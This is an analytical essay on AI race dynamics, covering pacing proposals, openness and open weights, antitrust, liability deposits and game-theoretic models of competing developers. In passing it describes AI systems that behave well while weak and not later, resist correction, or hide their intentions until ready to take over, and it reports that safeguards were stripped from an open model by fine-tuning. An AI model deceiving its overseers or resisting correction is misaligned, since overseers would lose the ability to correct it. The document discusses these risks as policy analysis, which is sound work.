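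Careful work may not be able to make the risk small, even if the risk depends on the builder's care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that careful work can do this. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead other companies to adopt better safety practices, and admits that staying ahead to set that example also speeds up the field. Zvi argues that speeding up the field to spread better practices is a bad trade if even the best practices are far from adequate.

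Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with it. The companies' support is weak evidence about what they would do, since each would benefit if the others slowed down and can praise the idea without committing to anything. The two governments' reactions suggest that the third step is far off.

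### Rivals, thieves and false reports

A company can help a competitor just by disclosing how fast it is progressing. If Anthropic says it is progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, a rival learns that automating research works and merits more investment, even if the methods are redacted. The harm is largest if the rival was unsure and had resources to spare, and small if it was already automating as fast as it could, as Kokotajlo expected. Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out this effect because the top speed in them is fixed and both firms can reach it whatever they know.

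Disclosure might also help thieves. A public ranking of internal models would show them which company to attack, and each person with access to the systems is another possible source of leaks. If the weights were stolen, the original developer could not undo the theft by slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's plan includes stronger protection against model theft. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would use the models through a monitored connection, without receiving the weights. This is much safer than publishing the weights, but ten thousand researchers would still be harder to supervise than six evaluators in an office.

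A company could also give a false picture of its progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped may be late but is always true. A real company might slow its visible projects and continue in secret, or give evaluators a weaker model than its best. Zvi doubts that any rule for written risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming them. Evaluators inside the company are harder to fool, because they can compare what it says with its training runs and computing budget. But he reports that the companies haven't given them the full access they promised, largely to protect intellectual property. As the CNA report notes, that property can also be relevant to the risk, and the companies choose who evaluates them.

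The last objection is that pacing could protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly preserve incumbents' profits. Agreements between rivals already face scrutiny under competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when doing so would clearly be beneficial. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons.

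In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its advantage by waiting for the laggard to catch up. A law that limited every company to the same speed would preserve the gaps between them. A law that limited only companies at the frontier would be closer to the model and leave room for newcomers, but more companies would then reach the frontier. The model has only two firms and no customers, so it can't show whether the added competition would be worth the added risk.

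## Publishing research, code and model weights

Publishing research, code or model weights helps others build advanced AI, whereas an evaluator can report how fast a company's AI is improving without giving that help. How much publication helps depends on what the company releases. A rival that reads about a better training method can use it in its next system if it has the computing power. Someone who downloads a finished model's weights can run and modify that model immediately, but still needs a great deal of computing power to train a better one. Published methods therefore mainly affect who builds advanced AI and when, while published weights mainly affect how many people can use existing AI.

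### Control and politics

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judges openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that have such AI to use it for the common good. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI would have solved the control problem but made the political problem worse. The control problem directly affects q, but the political problem does so only if "catastrophe" includes outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship.

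Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. A single lab that does this probably speeds up the field, because researchers elsewhere waste less effort rediscovering the same things. A rule that forced every company to publish might not speed it up, since companies may invest less in discoveries they can't profit from. Faster progress brings the benefits of AI sooner and might prevent other dangers, but it leaves less time for safety work. Safety researchers already share most of their results, so Bostrom expects extra openness to speed up the rest of the field more than safety research. He gives these effects fairly little weight, because slightly more openness would change the arrival date of advanced AI only modestly.

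He is more worried that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a control method takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a year's lead could wait for it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose the race by waiting. A developer with a small lead would also lose if it used a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower. Openness also brings more competitors close to the frontier, which makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

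A closer race helps with the political problem by making it less likely that one small group will monopolise AI. But it also makes a "singleton" less likely. This is Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a democratic world government or a tyranny. He fears that the lack of a singleton would be dangerous if some future technology made attack far easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that wrecked the environment, and nobody could afford to guard against it, every additional group with the technology would make disaster more likely.

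Openness also changes which groups can win the race to build AI. Suppose that building AI takes three key ideas, and that in a given period a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each one and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If both have to find all three themselves, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed, according to a formula in Bostrom's notes. If two of the ideas are already public, the team is only about seven times as likely. Publication could therefore let a small group take the last step if all it lacks is an idea, but governments and large companies have the advantage if what's missing is computing power.

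### Different advice for different information

Bostrom regards openness about safety methods as unambiguously good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about goals because it favours projects whose aims many people can accept. Rivals who expect to share in the benefits of such projects have less reason to cut corners on safety. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare and lets governments see when they might need to step in, but it may intensify the race, as it does in the 2013 model.

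His advice on code and science depends on timing. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever a lab publishes today will have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so early openness does little harm. The lab could publish at first and stop later. But if it keeps that option, it has made no binding promise to share advanced AI, and the hope of such a promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

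The advice also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom judges that a closer race raises existential risk on balance, which matters greatly to anyone who cares about future generations. People alive today might still prefer a closer race because it raises the chance that many people get a share of an enormously rich future. Even a tiny share would be a huge gain for someone who would otherwise get nothing.

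### Alexander's argument against openness

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a firmer conclusion in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. His argument rests on five premises.

1. A careless developer is faster than a careful one, because it skips the testing.
2. Publication gives the careless developer everything the careful one has learned, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.
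3. AI may go from weak to superhuman very suddenly. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, Alexander writes, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons.
4. Superhuman AI is hard to control. Its makers can test only weaker versions beforehand, and a system that behaves well while it is weak may not do so once it has more ways to cause trouble. It may also resist correction.
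5. Power in too few hands, the danger that openness is meant to prevent, is much less bad than extinction.

The first two premises make Dr. Amoral more likely to win, and the fourth makes that victory dangerous. The third rules out Altman's remedy, in which many AIs restrain the occasional bad one, because there would be no time for a balance to form among them. Bostrom doubts the remedy would work even without a sudden jump, since AIs built from one published design may all have the same flaw.

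Alexander supports the fifth premise with a dilemma. If AI improves slowly, governments will notice a company that is becoming too powerful and break it up. A company could become too powerful for its government to control only if AI improved suddenly, which is when publishing the designs would be most dangerous. The dilemma leaves out a company that gains power gradually with the government's help, or a government that takes over the AI and abuses it.

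Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted much of the argument in an email that became public in March 2024. He wrote that if AI improves suddenly and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. This plan to publish first and stop later has the weakness that Bostrom identified, which is that once the company stops publishing, outsiders can only trust its promise to share the benefits.

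Alexander has since revised the second premise. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he explains that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them compete at the frontier. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, so people with a model's weights can use it but not improve on it. That may be slightly overstated. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a post criticising scenarios that leave out open models, points out that other developers copied "reasoning", or training models to work through problems step by step, within a few months and sometimes for less than $5,000. Dr. Amoral now needs a data centre to overtake Dr. Good, but a published method can still save a lot of time.

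### The case for publishing

One reply is that secrecy has dangers of its own. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a few companies. People who have a model's weights can check it for hidden faults, keep their data private and adapt it to their own work. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

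Outside scrutiny matters most for q. Outsiders who can work on an AI's safety can also work on making it more powerful, but Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders are also more likely to work on something that benefits everyone, whereas insiders have private reasons to improve performance. The second reason could work in reverse for an unusually altruistic team, since openness would let in less conscientious people, but Bostrom adds that nearly every team will believe it is unusually altruistic.

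Giving outsiders access would let more people work on safety. This is a strong argument for access but a weaker one for publishing weights, because researchers could do much of that work through monitored access, as Kokotajlo proposes. The company would still choose who got access, though, and could shut out its critics, which it couldn't do if the weights were published.

Supporters also argue that criminals will get powerful AI anyway, so everyone else should have it for defence. This argument holds only if defenders can act on what the AI finds before attackers do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page features an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public but hadn't reached users, who were therefore still exposed even though defenders had found the faults first.

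Aguirre (2025) adds in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* that the United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, so they would gain little from technology that gave their enemies the same expertise. That is a good reason not to spread knowledge of weapons, but it is less convincing in the case of a hospital or small company, which has no security experts and might gain a lot from a free model.

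### Secrecy and publication compared

The arguments pull in opposite directions, and a simple example shows how they trade off. Suppose a careful leader would run a 15% risk of catastrophe if it built advanced AI first, while any of its rivals would run a 30% risk. If the leader keeps its research secret, it has a 70% chance of being first. If it publishes, rivals catch up and its chance falls to 40%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If somebody is certain to build AI and only the first system matters, the total risks are

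secrecy: 0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 30% = 19.5%

publication: 0.40 × 15% + 0.60 × 30% = 24%.

Publication can still be safer if the published work makes everyone's AI safer. The work would have to cut every developer's risk by about 19% of its value to get from 24% back to 19.5%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk with secrecy | Risk with publication | Cut in everyone's risk needed to break even |
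|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 24% | 19% |
| Publication lowers the leader's chance only to 60% | 19.5% | 21% | 7% |
| The leader's own risk is 25% | 26.5% | 28% | 5% |
| The leader's own risk is 5% | 12.5% | 20% | 38% |
| The closer race raises the leader's own risk to 20% | 19.5% | 26% | 25% |

The case for secrecy depends on how much safer the leader is than its rivals. If the leader is only as safe as its rivals, publication adds no risk, as in the fixed-probability model. If it is less safe, publication reduces the risk. A leader is a poor judge of its own relative safety, for the reason Bostrom gives.

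The 19% figure applies when the leader's own AI becomes safer too, which could happen if outsiders find faults in it. If the leader publishes only safety methods it already uses, its own AI becomes no safer, and the rivals' risk would have to fall by a quarter, from 30% to 22.5%.

The example also counts only accidents as catastrophes. Suppose a winner with a safe AI might use it to seize permanent power, which would also be a catastrophe, and publication would prevent this. Publication is then safer if the chance of such a takeover under secrecy is more than about 5.6%. Two people who accept every other number in the example could therefore give opposite advice if one fears tyranny and the other fears accidents.

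### Several builders in turn

As in the earlier Anthropic example, a rival may build its own AI after the leader has succeeded. If the two AIs' failures are independent and neither AI can stop the other, the total risk is again 40.5%, whoever goes first. Using secrecy to keep the leader ahead then doesn't reduce the risk, and anything that makes either AI safer is worth publishing.

Between these cases, the value of going first is proportional to the chance that the first safe AI stops or neutralises the next one. If that chance is 50%, the total risk is 30% with secrecy and about 32% with publication. Publication then needs to cut both developers' risk by only about 7% to match secrecy.

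But publication may also add developers. If it lets a second rival finish, and again no developer can stop the others, the total risk rises from 40.5% to 58%. Each developer's risk would have to fall by about 37% to offset the extra attempt. A leader that can't prevent others from building should therefore worry less about losing first place and more about how many new developers publishing would enable.

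### Sharing safety methods

Sharing only safety methods may not give a developer the benefits of publication without the drawbacks, because safety research often reveals how a system works or makes it more useful. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for the two countries' government AI safety institutes, suggests deciding what to share based on whether the information is proprietary or could advance AI capabilities, and whether a leak would increase national security risks. Low-risk information would go to an international network of institutes by default, and doubtful cases would need careful thought. The most sensitive material would go to trusted allies at most.

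Even a method that passes the test can make a race more dangerous, because developers may respond to it by taking less care. The 2013 race model can show when this happens. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 adopt a shared method, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. The method might halve the speed a team loses by taking precautions. Or it might reduce the chance that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster from 100% to 50%. Solving the model for each case gives these risks.

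| Range of capability (µ) | No shared method | Precautions half as costly | Carelessness half as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When µ is 2, both teams take full precautions without any shared method. If a shared method makes carelessness half as dangerous, each team gains more from extra speed than it loses in safety. Both then drop their precautions, and the risk rises from zero to 50%. Precautions that slow a team down less never raise the risk in this model. A tool that lets a company test just as thoroughly in half the time is therefore safer to share than one that makes a rushed system somewhat less likely to fail.

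Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model rivals exchanging safety methods. Their closest result is for the version in which the loser's care counts as well as the winner's, a situation that publication could create by leaving the loser with an advanced system of its own. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the safety each state chooses is proportional to

w + (1 − w)(1 − e),

where w is the winner's weight in overall safety and e is enmity. If the two states count equally, each chooses 45% less safety at an enmity of 0.9 than if only the winner counted, but at most 10% less at an enmity of 0.2. A state that hates to lose gets little from precautions that pay off when its rival wins.

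They also suggest agreements that share technology with weak laggards to keep them out of the race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, by offering states help with civilian nuclear technology if they don't build weapons. An AI developer could similarly offer rivals the use of its systems in return for restraint. Publication can't do this because it gives everyone the same thing unconditionally.

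### What a few months' lead can buy

How much secrecy achieves depends on how long others take to catch up without the leader's help. The progress of open-weight models gives a rough idea, since their makers usually can't see the code or weights of the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. By his calculation, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most of the open models he tracks were two to six months behind when they came out.

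Other measures give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models can also catch up by training on the outputs of leading models, a technique called distillation. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* says that Moonshot trained an earlier Kimi model partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. A company can therefore lose some of its lead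 just by selling access to its models.

A lead of this size leaves little time for safety work. Suppose a year's work on a finished system would halve its risk, from 30% to the 15% in the example above. A leader with only four months would reduce the risk to about 24%. It would then be only slightly safer than its rivals, so publication would break even if it cut everyone's risk by about 7%, instead of 19%.

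The true lead may be longer, because these comparisons use closed models that the public can already buy. If companies hold new models back for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guessed in 2025, the best open models are roughly six months to a year behind the best internal ones. If the leader in the example had a ten-month lead and used that time for safety instead of extending the lead, it could reduce its risk to about 17%.

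A gap of a few months may also matter more than it used to. Zvi judged the earlier Kimi model to be at least four months behind, and probably six, but added that "the months are denser now". In an exchange under *It Is Untenable*, the post's author asks Kokotajlo why his *AI 2027* scenario ignores open models, when models with the same frightening abilities would be public a year later. Kokotajlo replies that by then an army of superintelligences would be able to find and stop any terrorist who used them, though he says he isn't confident of this. His answer also depends on humans controlling those superintelligences, which is in doubt.

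### Weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off users. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model without the company knowing. There is no way to find every copy, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't recall the model, as AI Frontiers acknowledges in its case for openness.

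Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem, because the same kind of training that adds them can remove them. According to Aguirre, users stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

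Hardware limits who can use the largest models. A report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, recommends 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores far lower. The need for so many chips keeps the strongest models away from most amateurs, but not from states or well-funded criminals. Today's largest models will also get cheaper to run.

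Publishing model weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them secret can still release them later. When the danger is uncertain and testing could reveal it, this is a reason to wait even if release looks slightly better on today's evidence. The reason weakens once a rival has published an equally capable model, because withholding the weights then protects nobody. Uren (2026) makes this argument about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He argues that open models have come so close to the frontier that nobody can now confine hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

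### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic didn't sign. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, it issued a statement supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", although the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Parts of the Trump administration distrust open weights because the best ones are Chinese, but they haven't asked for a complete ban.

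A year earlier, AI Frontiers argued that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. For example, gene-synthesis companies can screen orders and banks can block payments. Its position allows for mandatory outside testing before release. It also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim now looks wrong for hacking, at which Alexander now calls AI very good and perhaps superhuman.

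Aguirre argues for restricting artificial general intelligence, which could copy itself, earn money and improve its own design. He compares its release to the introduction of cane toads or kudzu, species that nobody could remove once they had spread. He wants nobody to build such a system until people can definitely keep it under control. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Someone could support releasing today's models and oppose releasing artificial general intelligence, but would need a way to tell which kind a new model was.

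Alexander is now neutral on open weights. He expects them to prove unsustainable eventually, but thinks campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He thinks hacking doesn't meet that test, because governments would react long before the internet collapsed. He says the same of bioterrorism, though less confidently, because he expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and most past attacks killed nobody. He admits that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack as a warning. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI does meet the test, since the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. But he expects closed models to reach superintelligence about six months before open ones, which would leave some time to prepare if the closed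 models were safe.

His approach relies on governments being able to act after the first disaster. They could stop companies from releasing more capable models, but people would keep the weights they had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning is therefore safest if the first open model capable of serious harm cannot cause a catastrophe.

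## How the number of developers, liability and shared gains change the risk

Publication can make advanced AI more dangerous by letting more developers finish building it. The number of developers also matters before anyone finishes, because it affects how much each one devotes to safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom if the firm reaches AGI first, but it slows the firm down and so makes it less likely to be first.

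In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and q is higher. A firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins. With two equal firms, each wins half the time. With six, each wins only one race in six, and in the other five the outcome depends on a rival's safety work. A firm also gains more from extra speed when it has more rivals to take the prize from.

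### The critical number of firms

The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms expect to lose rather than gain from reaching AGI, but race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they race because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A simplified race shows how this can happen, though its equations and numbers are not the paper's. Suppose a firm that spends a share *a* of its resources on speed causes doom with probability *a* if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to its rivals, and doom is worth −1 to every firm. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take 20 months on average.

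Winning is worth 1 − 2a on average, since the firm gains 1 with probability 1 − a and loses 1 with probability a. Once the firm counts the added danger, a little more speed is worth 1 − 4a. Against that, it gives up U, the value to the firm of letting the race go on. In equilibrium the two are equal:

1 − 4a = U, where U = ra × (1 − (n + 1)a) / (0.05 + nra).

Here n is the number of firms and r is the yearly rate at which one firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. With the industry's total resources fixed, nr is 0.6.

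| Firms | Value of the race to each firm | Average wait for AGI | q | q if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 12.2 years | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 7.6 years | 21.9% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 6.7 years | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | −0.12 | 5.9 years | 28.1% | 28.7% |

The critical number here is three. If doom were nine times as bad as winning is good, it would be just over two.

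Doubling every firm's resources always brings AGI sooner, but, as in the paper, it lowers q when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises q when there are more. With one or two firms, each expects to gain from the race. More resources bring that gain closer, so a firm has more to lose by rushing and spends a larger share on safety. With six firms, each expects a loss, and more resources bring that loss closer, so each tries harder to win. A limit on computing power would therefore lower q only in a crowded race. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

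### Mergers, promises and public projects

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. In the simplified race, merging six firms into two lowers the risk q from 28.1% to 21.9%. A single firm still runs a 13.7% risk because it is impatient and counts only its own losses.

A merger also concentrates power. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an interview with Zvi, treats the choice between one AI power and several as a choice between dangers. If a permanent seizure of power by the winner counts as a catastrophe, merging six firms into two is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 8 percentage points to the chance that a winner with safe AI seizes power permanently. For a merger into one firm, the limit is about 17 points. Nobody has a good estimate of how much either merger would add. A merger within one country also would not end its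 race with other countries.

Firms could instead stay separate and commit to more safety. According to UChicago Harris, a convincing commitment by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down too. If one of two firms in the simplified race commits to spending 20% on speed instead of 21.9%, the other chooses 21.5%, and both are better off. The firm that commits gains much less than its rival, and it would lose slightly if it cut its speed spending to 15%. A firm therefore has a reason to commit first, but only to a small cut in speed spending.

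Industry-wide rules avoid this problem. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support such rules because common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety, and not necessarily out of public spirit. This could explain why companies in the race ask for it to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI has done so.

A government could also enter the race with a cautious project of its own. The paper finds that this can improve welfare because the project may win safely and private firms may respond with more care. The first effect is clearer than the second in the simplified race. If a public project joins two private firms, has the same resources as each of them and spends only 5% on speed, it wins a tenth of the time and q falls from 21.9% to 20.6%. But the private firms become slightly less careful because they have one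 more rival to lose to. If the public project shared its benefits, so that its safe success was worth 0.5 to each firm, they would become more careful than before and q would fall to 19.4%.

A government under pressure to beat a foreign rival might not stay cautious. If the public project behaved like a third private firm, q would rise to 25%. The case for adding a public project therefore depends on protecting it from the pressure that makes the private firms careless.

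### When more teams can make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams usually raise the risk, but the result depends on what the teams know. In their 2013 Oxford model, each new team adds its own capability, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. The next table applies the Oxford formulas at an enmity of 0.5. As before, µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

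| Range of capability (µ) | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | Only their own | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 10 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Only their own | 0.75% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 10 | Everyone's | 4.9% | 11.7% | 21.6% |

When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, each has less reason to be careful as more teams join, as with firms in the other model, though they all still take full precautions when µ is 10. When teams know everyone's capability, adding teams reduces how much safety the leader can maintain without losing its lead, because its advantage over the second team tends to shrink.

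When teams know only their own capability, adding a team affects the risk in two opposite ways. The capability a team needs before it will be fully careful rises, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five and 5.5 with ten. But a winner is dangerous only if it is weak and its rivals are even weaker, which is less likely with more teams. The second effect is stronger when µ is large. At a µ of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, then rises to 34% with ten.

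This exception offers little practical guidance. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They note that splitting up a team would help only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. The leading AI companies also know a lot about each other.

The risk may depend on who competes with whom as well as on the number of developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates 100 or more developers who either always follow safety precautions or never do. Unsafe development is much less common when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few than when everyone competes with everyone. A regulator might then be able to influence the whole field through the few developers with many competitors. However, a disaster in these simulations harms only the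 developers who took the risk, and the actual race to AGI has far fewer serious contenders.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, the finance researcher David Tan argues that a developer in a race may not take more care as the potential catastrophe gets worse, even if the catastrophe would harm the developer too.

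Two states can each deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss that each state suffers in a catastrophe. If the second state gets nothing from the winner's success, the payoffs are

first state: (1 − q)V − qD − I

second state: −qD.

The term qD cancels when a state compares the two, as it does in Papenhausen's game once the rival is sure to build. Going first is therefore better whenever V is above I/(1 − q), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + qD)/(1 − q). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. An authority that counted both states' losses would set a higher threshold, at (I + 2qD)/(1 − q).

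With q at 20% and I at 10, the thresholds are as follows.

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Going first beats going second | Deploying beats no AGI | Deploying is good for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Suppose V is 30 and D is 100. The state that goes first expects a payoff of −6 and the second expects −20, so each prefers to go first. If D rises to 1,000, the expected payoffs fall to −186 and −200. The advantage of going first is still 14, but the suicide region is much wider.

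The race is worse if two rival states each think their own AI is safer, although at most one can be right. A state that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30% sees an extra benefit in going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the difference in risk times D. With D at 100, the premium is 10, which lowers the threshold from 12.5 to zero. The premium grows with D, so the states most afraid of catastrophe may hurry most.

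### What the cancellation assumes

The loss cancels only if a state faces exactly the same danger whether it waits or deploys. This requires the rival to deploy at once and at the same risk.

Let p be the probability that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. Waiting then costs pqD on average, and deploying is better only if

(1 − q)V − I > (1 − p)qD.

The loss D now affects the comparison again. In the example with V at 30, a state should deploy if it is more than 30% sure that its rival will. If D is 1,000, it has to be more than 93% sure. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a state from deploying unless its rival is certain to deploy, which is why Papenhausen's race becomes a stag hunt when both sides fear catastrophe enough.

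The rival may also deploy later and more safely. If the rival would take another year and cut its risk from 20% to 10%, waiting exposes this state to half the risk. Waiting is then better if D is above 140.

Tan says he models a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption may fit the last days before deployment, when a state has good evidence that its rival is about to act. It is a much stronger assumption about the years before, and *Against racing to AGI* disputes it, arguing that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Tan also leaves the value of waiting to future work. His thresholds come from a single comparison between going first and going second, even though safety in his model improves with time.

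Models that let both sides hold back give different results. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard favours pacing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* concludes that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating on an agreement, but that detection is needed to stop a state from cheating just to get AGI first.

Because of the same cancellation, Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, wouldn't slow the race. If the disaster only raised both states' estimates of D, it wouldn't change their decisions once each was sure that the other would deploy. It could still slow them before that point, or lead governments to change what developers stand to gain and lose.

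### Making the first mover pay

One such change is a penalty that falls only on the state or company that deploys. Because the second mover doesn't pay it, the penalty doesn't cancel. If the first mover owes P in a catastrophe, the threshold for going first rises to

(I + qP)/(1 − q).

When P is 2D, this threshold equals the one that is best for both states together. Tan calls this the double liability rule. The developer already suffers its own loss, but that loss has cancelled out of its comparison, so the penalty has to cover both its own loss and the rival's. In the example with D at 100, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

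After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring or pay an ordinary liability claim. Tan therefore wants developers to put up money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

The paper's formula multiplies the penalty by q, as if the developer paid only when its AI went wrong. If the developer is instead sure to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, the deposit needs to be only 2qD, or 40 instead of 200. When V is 30, a deposit of 14 is enough to remove the advantage of going first. But such a deposit deters only uncertified deployment. A certified developer gets its money back, so the remaining risk depends on how good the certification is.

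Even 2qD would be enormous for a real extinction risk. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit 2D, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people survive. He argues that it would also make extinction less likely, because both kinds of disaster come from the same failures of alignment and a developer can't tell in advance which kind a given failure will cause. This is plausible if the certificate tests for those failures, but less so if developers can pass by fixing small, visible faults while a rarer and more dangerous one goes unnoticed.

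The two players are also sovereign states, and it isn't clear who could make either of them pay. A government can make its own companies pay, so liability looks more practical within a country than between countries. A state that expects victory to bring lasting dominance might also be willing to lose the deposit.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to more players and considers labs that pool complementary data, computing power and discoveries. A broken agreement is easier to notice when there are few labs. But pooling speeds up development, and in the paper's model, cooperation increases the expected damage unless the labs pay a fee for the acceleration.

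### Sharing the prize

A penalty leaves the prize as large as before. Tan's other remedy is to give the second mover a share S of the value of safe AGI. The threshold for going first then becomes

I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q)).

In the example, a share of 40% raises it to 62.5, the level that is best for both states. The required share rises with D but stays below one-half. At one-half, neither state gains by going first, whatever the value of V, and each would rather let the other pay the cost of deployment. That might delay even a safe and valuable AGI. Tan thinks too much delay is the better error because people can recover from it, except those who die while they wait.

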